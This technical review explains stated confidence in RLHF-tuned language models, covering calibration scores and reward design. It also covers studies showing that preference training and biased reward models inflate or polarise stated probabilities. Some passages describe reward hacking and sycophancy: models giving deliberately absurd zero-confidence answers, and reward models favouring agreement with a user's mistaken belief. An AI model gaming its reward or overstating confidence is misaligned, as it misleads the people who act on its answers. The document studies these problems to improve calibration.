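# Stated Confidence in RLHF-Tuned Language Models: Faithful Posterior, Hedge or Polarised Output?

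## What a stated probability is, and what it could be faithful to

Stated confidence is the probability a language model writes in its own answer, usually because the prompt asks for one. Programs that call these models often request it in JSON, a plain format of labelled fields that software can read. To the question of who directed *Fight Club*, a model might return this:

`{"answer": "David Fincher", "confidence": 0.95}`

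When a model states 0.95 confidence in an answer, the number is harder to check than the answer, because it isn't obvious what the number would have to agree with to be right. It might estimate how often answers like this one are true, describe something about the network that produced it, or just be the sort of number that tends to follow the word "confidence". The difference matters to anyone who acts on the number, for instance by sending every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer. Training may also have distorted the number. Most chat models have gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers people prefer, and people may prefer a decisive number to an accurate one.

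### From next-token prediction to a printed number

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024) illustrate this with the film question in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The first draw might give "David", and the second, with "David" now in the input, might give "Fincher". The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

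Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then give it that tendency through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good replies.

RLHF usually follows, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two parts. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers now combine these steps with other methods, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*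 (2025) describes the field's growth into a broader suite of "post-training" techniques. Attributing a finished model's habits to RLHF therefore requires a comparison that isolates its effect.

This process doesn't give the model a separate way to measure its confidence. The model generates "0.95" token by token, just as it generates "Fincher". How many tokens a number takes depends on the model. "99" is one token for Llama-3 and two for Gemma and Qwen, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). After generating "0.", a model that works digit by digit spreads its probability over the ten digits. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "9", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "6". The most likely output, to one decimal place, is 0.9, but the probability-weighted average is 0.81. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses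 an average of this kind as an alternative confidence score.

The 0.9 in the text is easy to confuse with the 0.5 inside the network. The 0.9 is a claim about who directed a film, while the 0.5 is the chance of printing a particular digit. The 0.5 belongs to the number-token distribution, the probabilities the network gives to each number it could print in that place.

### Four things the number could match

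The oldest standard for judging a stated probability is accuracy. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after each of its arithmetic answers. They judged these numbers by calibration, which requires that a fraction p of all answers given with confidence p be correct, or Pr(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so the fact that Fincher directed the film does not establish whether 0.95 was a better number than 0.6. Calibration also does not show how the model produced the number. As Lin and colleagues pointed out, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

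A stated probability could also be faithful to how often the model gives the same answer when asked the question again. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 fresh conversations, Keeling and Street explain, researchers infer a confidence of around 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer about 40% confidence in Fincher. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, base their notion of faithfulness on this idea, so "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) turns the idea into a score, 1 minus the average gap between the confidence a sentence expresses and the model's internal confidence in it. The score can be computed without knowing the correct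 answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 samples and states 0.95 is perfectly faithful in this sense.

The resampling rate is an imperfect target because it depends on temperature, a setting that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Suppose an answer has probability 0.7 and its only rival has 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the leading answer rises to 0.84, and near zero it appears almost every time, although the network's parameters have not changed. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice, but they find no established mechanism that would make repetition a reliable sign of belief. Other ways of estimating internal confidence also disagree with one another. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a model's measured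 faithfulness depends strongly on the estimator. A claim that a model's stated confidence is unfaithful therefore needs to specify the measure it is being compared with.

*Position* (2026) describes a hybrid of accuracy and resampling. The model estimates its chance of success before answering, and the researcher scores that estimate against the share of repeated samples that are correct.

A stated probability could also match the degree of belief that best predicts what the model does. If a person claims to be 95% certain but turns down an even-money bet, we have reason to doubt that figure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a single hidden number that predicts a model's answers and decisions, and the stated probability as one noisy measurement of it. Matching this belief is different from being accurate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026),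 in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, observe that a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs, and that a model can state probabilities that do not reflect whatever governs its decisions. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), for example, the choice probabilities a model gave when asked differed from those its actual choices implied.

The most demanding candidate is a Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner should hold after taking its evidence into account. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, which is the simplest. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves even odds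 to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength moves the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

Posteriors must also be consistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another when exactly one of them must happen. A bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.10 and pay back exactly 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10. The paper tests for such guaranteed losses in the probabilities three models stated for 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half the sets allowed a guaranteed loss for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set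 in 30 for Gemma 4. A 0.95 stated in a fresh chat may therefore not fit with the model's other answers in any single probability distribution.

Filbry and colleagues also gave models an explicit prior and all the likelihoods for an invented protein-classification task. Recent models came close to the exact posterior when they could reason at length first, but missed it when they had to answer immediately. This is a real capability, but the film question doesn't supply a prior. Nobody can list the evidence a network absorbed about David Fincher, so the posterior that its 0.95 should equal can't be computed. A coherent posterior can also be far from the truth if it started from a bad prior.

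Researchers have studied these targets unevenly. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers on measuring uncertainty in language models. Of these, 146 tested their measure against correctness, and six tested it against faithfulness, meaning agreement between the model's own signals.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

A model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it gives the same correct answer every time on half the questions, while on the other half it gives the correct answer in 40% of samples and scattered wrong ones in the rest. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but the stated number differs from the resampling rate by at least 30 points on every question, and a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

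To see how the standard scores treat such cases, take five invented forecasts:

| Stated confidence | Was the answer right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.16 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups with similar stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

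ECE = Σ w × |a − c|

Here w is a group's share of all the forecasts, a is the fraction of its answers that were right, and c is its mean stated confidence. The 0.9 group was right two times in three, a gap of 0.233 with weight 0.6. The 0.4 group was right half the time, a gap of 0.1 with weight 0.4. The ECE is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. (With five forecasts most of that could be luck; a serious test needs far more.)

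The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared errors, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The five errors sum to 1.35, so the score is 0.27 (lower is better). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief. If the belief is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q.

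Replacing all five numbers with 0.6, the overall share of right answers, lowers the ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.24. But because the forecasts are now identical, they lose discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The original forecasts score 3.5 out of 6 right-wrong pairs, or 0.58, while the constant 0.6 scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

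The Brier score combines the two qualities, but it can be split into three terms. For the original forecasts, 0.27 = 0.037 − 0.007 + 0.24. The first term, reliability, penalises miscalibration. The second, resolution, rewards separating likely from unlikely answers, and the third depends only on how varied the outcomes were. Changing the 0.9 forecasts to 0.67 and the 0.4 forecasts to 0.5 would remove the reliability penalty without changing the ranking.

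Even when a model is well calibrated, if its confidence only weakly separates correct answers from wrong ones, reducing errors can mean withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

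### Polarised and hedged output

The probabilities that trained models state may be polarised, clustering at or near 0 and 1 more than the model's information supports, or hedged, sitting closer to 0.5 than that information supports. Both distortions are easiest to see in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. Polarising a probability means multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1, and hedging means multiplying by a number between 0 and 1.

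| Probability the information supports | Log-odds doubled | Log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.81 |

The doubled entry for 0.80 matches the earlier posterior after two independent pieces of 4-to-1 evidence. A model that starts from even odds and doubles its log-odds is in effect counting all its evidence twice. The table also shows why a high probability is not necessarily polarised. *Fight Club* is a well-documented film, so 0.95 may well be a hedge.

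To estimate the distortion from data, researchers fit a line: log-odds of being right = a + b × stated log-odds. A slope b below 1 means the stated probabilities were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they were too close to 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) interprets prediction-market prices this way. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the same model to novices who judged whether images of blood cells were cancerous, and found slopes of about 0.28 before any help from AI. At that slope, and with a near zero, a stated 90% corresponds to about a 65% chance of being right. Some of the novices then practised with an image classifier that had the opposite fault. It was right 94% of the time but, having been trained on human judgements of the same kind of image, gave probabilities too close to 50% for that accuracy.

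A low slope doesn't by itself show that the stated number exaggerates a moderate probability inside the network. Random noise in the stated number also pulls the slope below 1, because some of the extreme values are then extreme by accident. Exaggeration also can't explain a general upward bias, since stretching probabilities away from 0.5 never moves one across it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a forecasting model whose answers at a stated 0.75 were right only 44% of the time, so some of that error must be an upward shift.

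A single model's stated confidence can also be wrong in different ways on different tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, but the size of the gap depended on the task. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems it mostly got wrong, with a median accuracy of 21%. When they then tested it on questions where the median was 65%, its stated confidence was too low.

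## What preference training rewards when a model states a probability

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a graph that OpenAI published in 2023, showing GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the token probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D roughly matched how often each letter was right, but afterwards they matched much less well. A reader on the forum LessWrong took this to mean that GPT-4 had learned to state exaggerated probabilities to earn more reward. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that the graph almost certainly showed token probabilities. There is a good reason for those to change even if nothing has gone wrong.

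### Always giving the likeliest answer

Suppose that, given a model's information, answer A has an 80% chance of being right and answer B has a 20% chance. Christiano pointed out that a user wants this model to answer A every time, or better still "probably A". Answering A in 80% of conversations and B in the rest would be right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, rather than 80%. But if the model always answers A, its probability of answering A is 1 and no longer measures its belief in A.

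Preference training can reward a model for always giving the most likely answer, even if the raters are unbiased. Suppose answer A is right in 80% of cases and the only alternative is right in the rest. Let x be the probability of answering A, and let each right answer earn one point. The expected reward is 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, which keeps rising until x = 1. In pretraining, the loss is instead minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the text that came next. If A comes next in 80% of cases, the expected loss is −0.8 log x − 0.2 log(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.8. Kalai and colleagues use a related argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training hasn't finished. They note that this doesn't guarantee calibration at every level of confidence.

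One commenter still found it curious that RLHF didn't amount to a proper loss on factual questions. If it did, the token probabilities would match the model's beliefs, and training would push them toward calibration. A reward for single answers can't achieve this, however truthful the raters are. Another reply noted that the graph looked much better between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. Christiano's argument doesn't explain this by itself, because if A's probability goes from 0.8 to 1, B's goes from 0.2 to 0, which is an error of the same size at the low end.

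Christiano thought RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule, even when the prompt asks for a probability, because the learned reward doesn't make good quantitative trade-offs. He expected the RLHF model to state probabilities about as well as the base model, or modestly better if the training was careful.

### Rewards that make the honest number best

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability its information supports. If that probability is q and the model states p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q. Small changes to the reward change the best p. The table shows which stated probability has the highest expected reward under each of six rewards when the information supports 0.7 or 0.4.

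| Reward | Best number at 0.7 | Best number at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared error | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| p if right, 1 − p if wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Minus the squared error, plus 0.2p | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Minus the squared error, plus half the squared distance of p from 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Minus the squared error, minus the squared distance of p from 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong, whatever p is | Any | Any |

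The second reward can favour exaggeration, even though it rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. If a model has a 0.7 probability of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.70. The third reward adds a bonus for sounding sure, which raises every stated probability by the same amount. The fourth rewards decisiveness in either direction, which polarises the stated probabilities, and the fifth rewards caution, which produces hedging.

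The last reward does not depend on the stated probability. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning at the time used rewards of this kind. An honest probability earns the same reward as any other, so the one the model states depends on its behaviour before training and on side effects of the training.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a general condition for honesty. Let f(c) be the reward for stating confidence c with a right answer, and g(c) the reward for stating it with a wrong one. The expected reward, q f(c) + (1 − q) g(c), can peak at c = q only if its slope there is zero:

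q f′(q) = −(1 − q) g′(q)

At a stated 0.9, then, raising the number slightly must lower the reward nine times as much when the answer is wrong as it raises the reward when the answer is right. At 0.99 the ratio is 99 to 1. Squared error gives the required ratio at every probability. A more exact version of Christiano's worry is that a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and nothing in that procedure makes it reproduce these ratios.

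The condition also assumes that the grader knows which answers are right. If a rater can't tell, f and g are the same function, and the model scores best by stating whichever number the rater likes most, regardless of the evidence. If a rater can partly tell, a proper score rewards the model for predicting the rater's verdict. Suppose a rater accepts every right answer but also 30% of the wrong ones. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the model scores best by stating 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

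Automatic graders usually have access to the correct answer, but most give no credit for doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no points for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose announcing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

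Averaging the reward over all thresholds leads back to the Brier score. Suppose a model that states confidence c answers at every threshold t below c and abstains at the rest, with points rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2. Doubling both gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is one point for correctness minus the squared error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of this form, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* also trains models on correctness combined with a Brier score.

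The point for correctness is necessary because, under the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. With one point for correctness, an honest attempt that has probability q of being correct, and states confidence q, scores q² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct always score higher. If the designer doubles the weight on the squared error, the average becomes 2q² − q. This is negative below q = 0.5, so on a hard question an honest attempt scores worse than a deliberate wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

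Even a proper reward can penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. When an answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, a squared-error reward lowers the expected reward by 0.04 for stating either 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. Another proper reward in Tan and colleagues' paper gives f(c) = c for a right answer and g(c) = c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. With this reward, the loss is about 0.03 for stating 0.3 and 0.06 for stating 0.7. A model that never quite reaches the optimum may therefore end up underconfident, even though stating the true probability still earns the highest expected reward.

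Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a logarithmic loss that weights the two outcomes differently. If the loss when an answer is right counts three times as much, a model that gives its answer probability q of being right does best to report 3q/(3q + 1 − q), so 0.5 becomes 0.75 and 0.8 becomes 0.92. A user who knows the weights can recover the original probability, but this is impossible under the fourth reward in the table, which turns every probability of 0.75 or more into 1. Gans argues for training on a proper loss and applying preferences afterwards, partly because lost distinctions can't be recovered. But he also finds cases where building the preferences into training is better, because people may not have the attention to use a detailed probability well.

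### How far training moves the printed number

In practice developers don't let the model maximise reward freely. The standard objective charges it for moving away from its starting distribution π₀:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from the new distribution π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and β sets the price of moving. The best distribution is

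π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, call this distribution π* and let Z be the sum we divide by to make its probabilities add to 1. Substitution turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is largest when π = π*. Real training only approximates this solution because the network and the data are limited.

The formula shows how raters' preference for certain numbers changes the confidence a model states. Suppose the starting model prints "60", "80" or "95" with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and β is 0.5. If raters like confident answers, the rewards might be 0, 0.5 and 1. The weight of "95" becomes 0.25 × e² = 1.85 out of a total of 3.20, so its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.58.

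| Printed number | Starting probability | Reward for sounding sure | Result | Reward for caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 95 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Mean number | 76 | | 86 | | 67 |

The most likely report moves from 60 to 95 under the first reward, while reversing the rewards lowers the mean to 67. Neither result is necessarily a distortion. If 86% of such answers are right, the first reward has corrected a model that used to hedge, but only by luck, because these rewards don't depend on whether the answer is right.

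The rewards in this example correspond to fairly mild preferences among raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. With a difference of 1, raters choose the "95" version over the "60" version 73% of the time, or at odds of about 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the model's starting odds by the square of the raters' odds, about 7.4.

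A proper reward, by comparison, can be weak. When the evidence supports 0.7, stating "95" instead of "80" worsens the expected squared error by only 0.0525. A preference for confident-sounding answers worth 0.06 on the same scale would outweigh that difference. With β = 0.5 and the squared error as the only reward, the three probabilities barely change, to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. Reducing the probability of "95" to 2% requires a β of about 0.02.

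A small β concentrates the number-token distribution on the number with the highest reward, which could be 60. Christiano's first point therefore applies to numbers too. A well-trained model should print its single best estimate every time, so its output is polarised only if the printed number itself is too extreme, and a very high probability on one number isn't a sign of that.

### The case for asking the model to state the probability

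*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), a position paper for ICML, builds a general argument on the same distinction between belief and best response. It separates distribution estimation (matching the frequencies in some data) from response prediction (giving the best single output).

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model of text should continue a sentence about the toss with "heads" as often as writers do, which might be 70% of the time if they favour heads. A model trying to predict the toss should answer "heads" every time. Neither rate matches the coin's probability, but if the prompt asks for that probability, the best response is "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, and they consider it the theoretically sound way to get probabilities about the world from a language model, unless developers train a separate estimator.

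Wagner and Abend object to token probabilities for two reasons. First, text is a skewed record of events because people leave out what seems obvious. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for example, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Second, even if a model's beliefs were perfectly accurate, its token probabilities would match events only if it sampled answers in proportion to those beliefs, and that is a bad strategy for a model trying to be right. They therefore describe much of the reported overconfidence in token probabilities as a "category error".

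This also counts against judging faithfulness by resampling. Wagner and Abend discuss an example from Yona and colleagues in which one model gives a birth date without qualification and another gives the same date with a statement of uncertainty. If the goal is accuracy, both should give that date every time. A model can therefore repeat the same answer in every sample and still be uncertain, so the second model's caution may be right.

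Wagner and Abend reject two views that each have some support. The first is that probabilities from a text model are reliable estimates of events, perhaps after a simple transformation. The second is that token probabilities remain usable even when the prompt asks for an answer. The graph of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning supports the first view, at least for multiple-choice letters. For the second, suppose the earlier model with an 80% chance on A starts with those token probabilities. If a right answer earns one point, A has an advantage of 0.6 in expected reward, and at β = 0.5 training moves its token probability to about 0.93. Someone who knew β and the reward could work back to 0.8. As β shrinks, however, the probability of every leading answer approaches 1, and the differences become too small to use.

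The case for stated probabilities also has a gap, because stating the true probability is the best response only if the reward makes it so. Wagner and Abend accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they see no fundamental obstacle to fixing this with better training. Christiano's second claim is consistent with that view, but it casts doubt on whether preference training, which uses a reward learned from human choices, produces well-calibrated probabilities.

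### The direction depends on what raters reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that applies to any measurable feature of an answer. After ideal training, the average of that feature changes by

Cov(feature, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. (They write β for the inverse of the β used here.) If the feature is the stated confidence, its average rises when high numbers tend to appear in answers with large reward weights, and falls when they tend to appear in answers with small ones.

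Training can raise a model's average stated probability even if the reward doesn't favour confidence. If the starting model tends to state higher probabilities for its right answers, a reward for correctness alone will raise the average by making those answers more common. Accuracy rises as well, so a higher average after training doesn't prove that the model has become overconfident.

Training can also push a model toward cautious answers when raters usually prefer confident ones. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pressure is weak and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the direction depends on the average log-odds of those choices. For example, there might be ten equally common comparisons between a confident answer and a cautious one. In nine of them, raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time. In the tenth, where the confident answer is obviously wrong,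 they choose it 1% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the confident answer total 3.6 across the first nine comparisons and are −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is negative and training would push toward caution. Under stronger pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can reverse the direction.

Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The public reward models they tested scored such agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. A reward like that could raise the stated probability of a claim the user believes and lower that of a claim the user rejects. Averaged over many users, the two shifts might cancel and leave no visible bias.

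If raters prefer decisive answers, preference training should therefore push stated probabilities toward 0% and 100%. If they prefer caution, it should pull the probabilities toward the middle, and if they give a flat bonus for confidence, it should raise all of the probabilities. Theory can't predict which of these preferences a particular group of raters has, or how strongly a developer trained on it, so researchers have to compare the probabilities a model states before and after preference training.

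## Comparing models before and after preference training

The best-known comparison is a graph of GPT-4's calibration that OpenAI published in 2023. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the finished one.

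These are token probabilities for multiple-choice answers, not stated confidence, and as Christiano argued, they can become extreme even if the model's information is sound. The graph also compares the model before and after a long process in which OpenAI trained it both to follow instructions and to score well on a reward model, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### From base model to chat model

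One possible culprit is the chat template, the fixed text and turn markers that a program wraps around a conversation before passing it to the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran each base model, then its instruction-tuned version without the chat template, then the tuned version with it. These are the averages on MMLU:

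| | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE of answer-letter probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ECE of stated percentages | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Tuning accounted for most of the worsening on both measures, and the template added a little more. But the template's effect on stated percentages varied a lot between models. It cut the smaller Llama's error from 0.65 to 0.51 and raised the larger one's from 0.21 to 0.41.

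The base models were already poor at stating percentages, with an average error of 0.39. The common claim that base models are well calibrated is about their token probabilities, so it doesn't imply that their stated percentages were accurate until RLHF made them worse.

The errors in the last row are also large partly because of how the test worked. The researchers asked the model for its confidence in each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers it rated were wrong. A model that stated 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75, and the smaller Gemma reached 0.71. The test mostly measures how readily a model endorses a wrong answer it is given, which may differ from its confidence in an answer it chose.

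The tuned models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer both in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the user's message. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, and the ECE was 0.18 higher. The gap in confidence was under 2 points for the larger Llama, 35 for the larger Qwen and 11 for GPT-5.2. The models' average confidences in the four options added up to well over 100% in both conditions.

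It is reasonable for a model to have some extra confidence in its own answers. A model usually writes an answer because its network gave that answer a high probability, so an answer's presence in the assistant's turn is evidence that it is right. This did not hold in the multiple-choice test, because the researchers had put every option there themselves. The gap remained when the models answered freely. It was 10 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 17 points on a version of MMLU without options, and calibration was again better when the answer was in the user's message. The wording of the question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the turn may not explain the whole gap. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to get better-calibrated confidence from an existing model.

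This experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from preference training, because "instruction-tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, including training on example answers, RLHF and, for some models, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

### Adding only preference training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of RLHF by starting from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They first compared two pairs of public models, each pair consisting of a model before and after preference training. One pair's developers had used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and the other's had used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which fits the language model to people's comparisons without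 a separate reward model. The researchers asked each model for an answer and then a confidence score from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores were spread fairly widely before preference training, and nearly all were near the top of the scale afterwards.

However, accuracy may also have risen. Leng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B themselves, on about 20,000 prompts. In ordinary RLHF, none of the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the ordinary reward model scored the whole reply, including the stated confidence. The table gives Llama's results on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. The last two rows are corrected forms of RLHF.

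| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| RLHF, no confidence prompts | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| RLHF with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| RLHF with a corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with a corrected reward formula (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

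The fourth column is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest that mean confidence can be. Mean confidence reaches this limit if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

Ordinary RLHF mostly improved Llama's calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it made calibration worse. Across six datasets, with and without reasoning, it lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by almost five points while the limit on mean confidence barely moved, so the gap between them narrowed. Mistral's ECE changed by less than two points on every dataset when the model answered directly. This may be partly because the researchers penalised Mistral five times as heavily as Llama for moving away from its starting distribution and used a fifth of the learning rate.

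The version with confidence prompts is a better test because the reward model scored the stated confidence. Llama's ECE was higher after RLHF than before in nine of the twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with direct answers, the model was right 10.46% of the time, with an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model with that accuracy that stated 10 out of 10 for every answer would get exactly the same scores. The starting model was nearly as bad on these problems, with a mean confidence of up to 98%, but its stated confidence still varied. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so stated confidence went from a weak signal of which answers were right to one barely better than chance.

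The ordinary reward model is the likely cause of the higher stated confidence. The run with the corrected reward model used the same prompts and produced lower stated confidence, so asking for a confidence during training doesn't cause the increase by itself.

### Reward models prefer high numbers

Leng and colleagues tested that explanation directly by adding made-up confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They used reward models to score two copies of the same answer that differed only in this rating, which was high (7 to 10) in one and low (0 to 3) in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair.

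A reward model should favour high confidence scores on good answers but not on bad ones. When the researchers attached a low score to the better answer and a high score to the worse one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. All the reward models they tested had some bias of this kind. It weakened, but didn't disappear, when the researchers removed the instruction that introduced the confidence scale.

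A consistent preference like this raises the stated number even if it is mild, according to the formula for how training reweights a model's outputs. The preference doesn't show that human raters like high numbers. The data for training reward models rarely contains stated confidences, so these models had probably seen few comparisons between a "9" and a "2". They may have generalised from raters' liking for assertive wording, or from texts in which high scores accompany good things. Leng and colleagues didn't test which explanation is correct.

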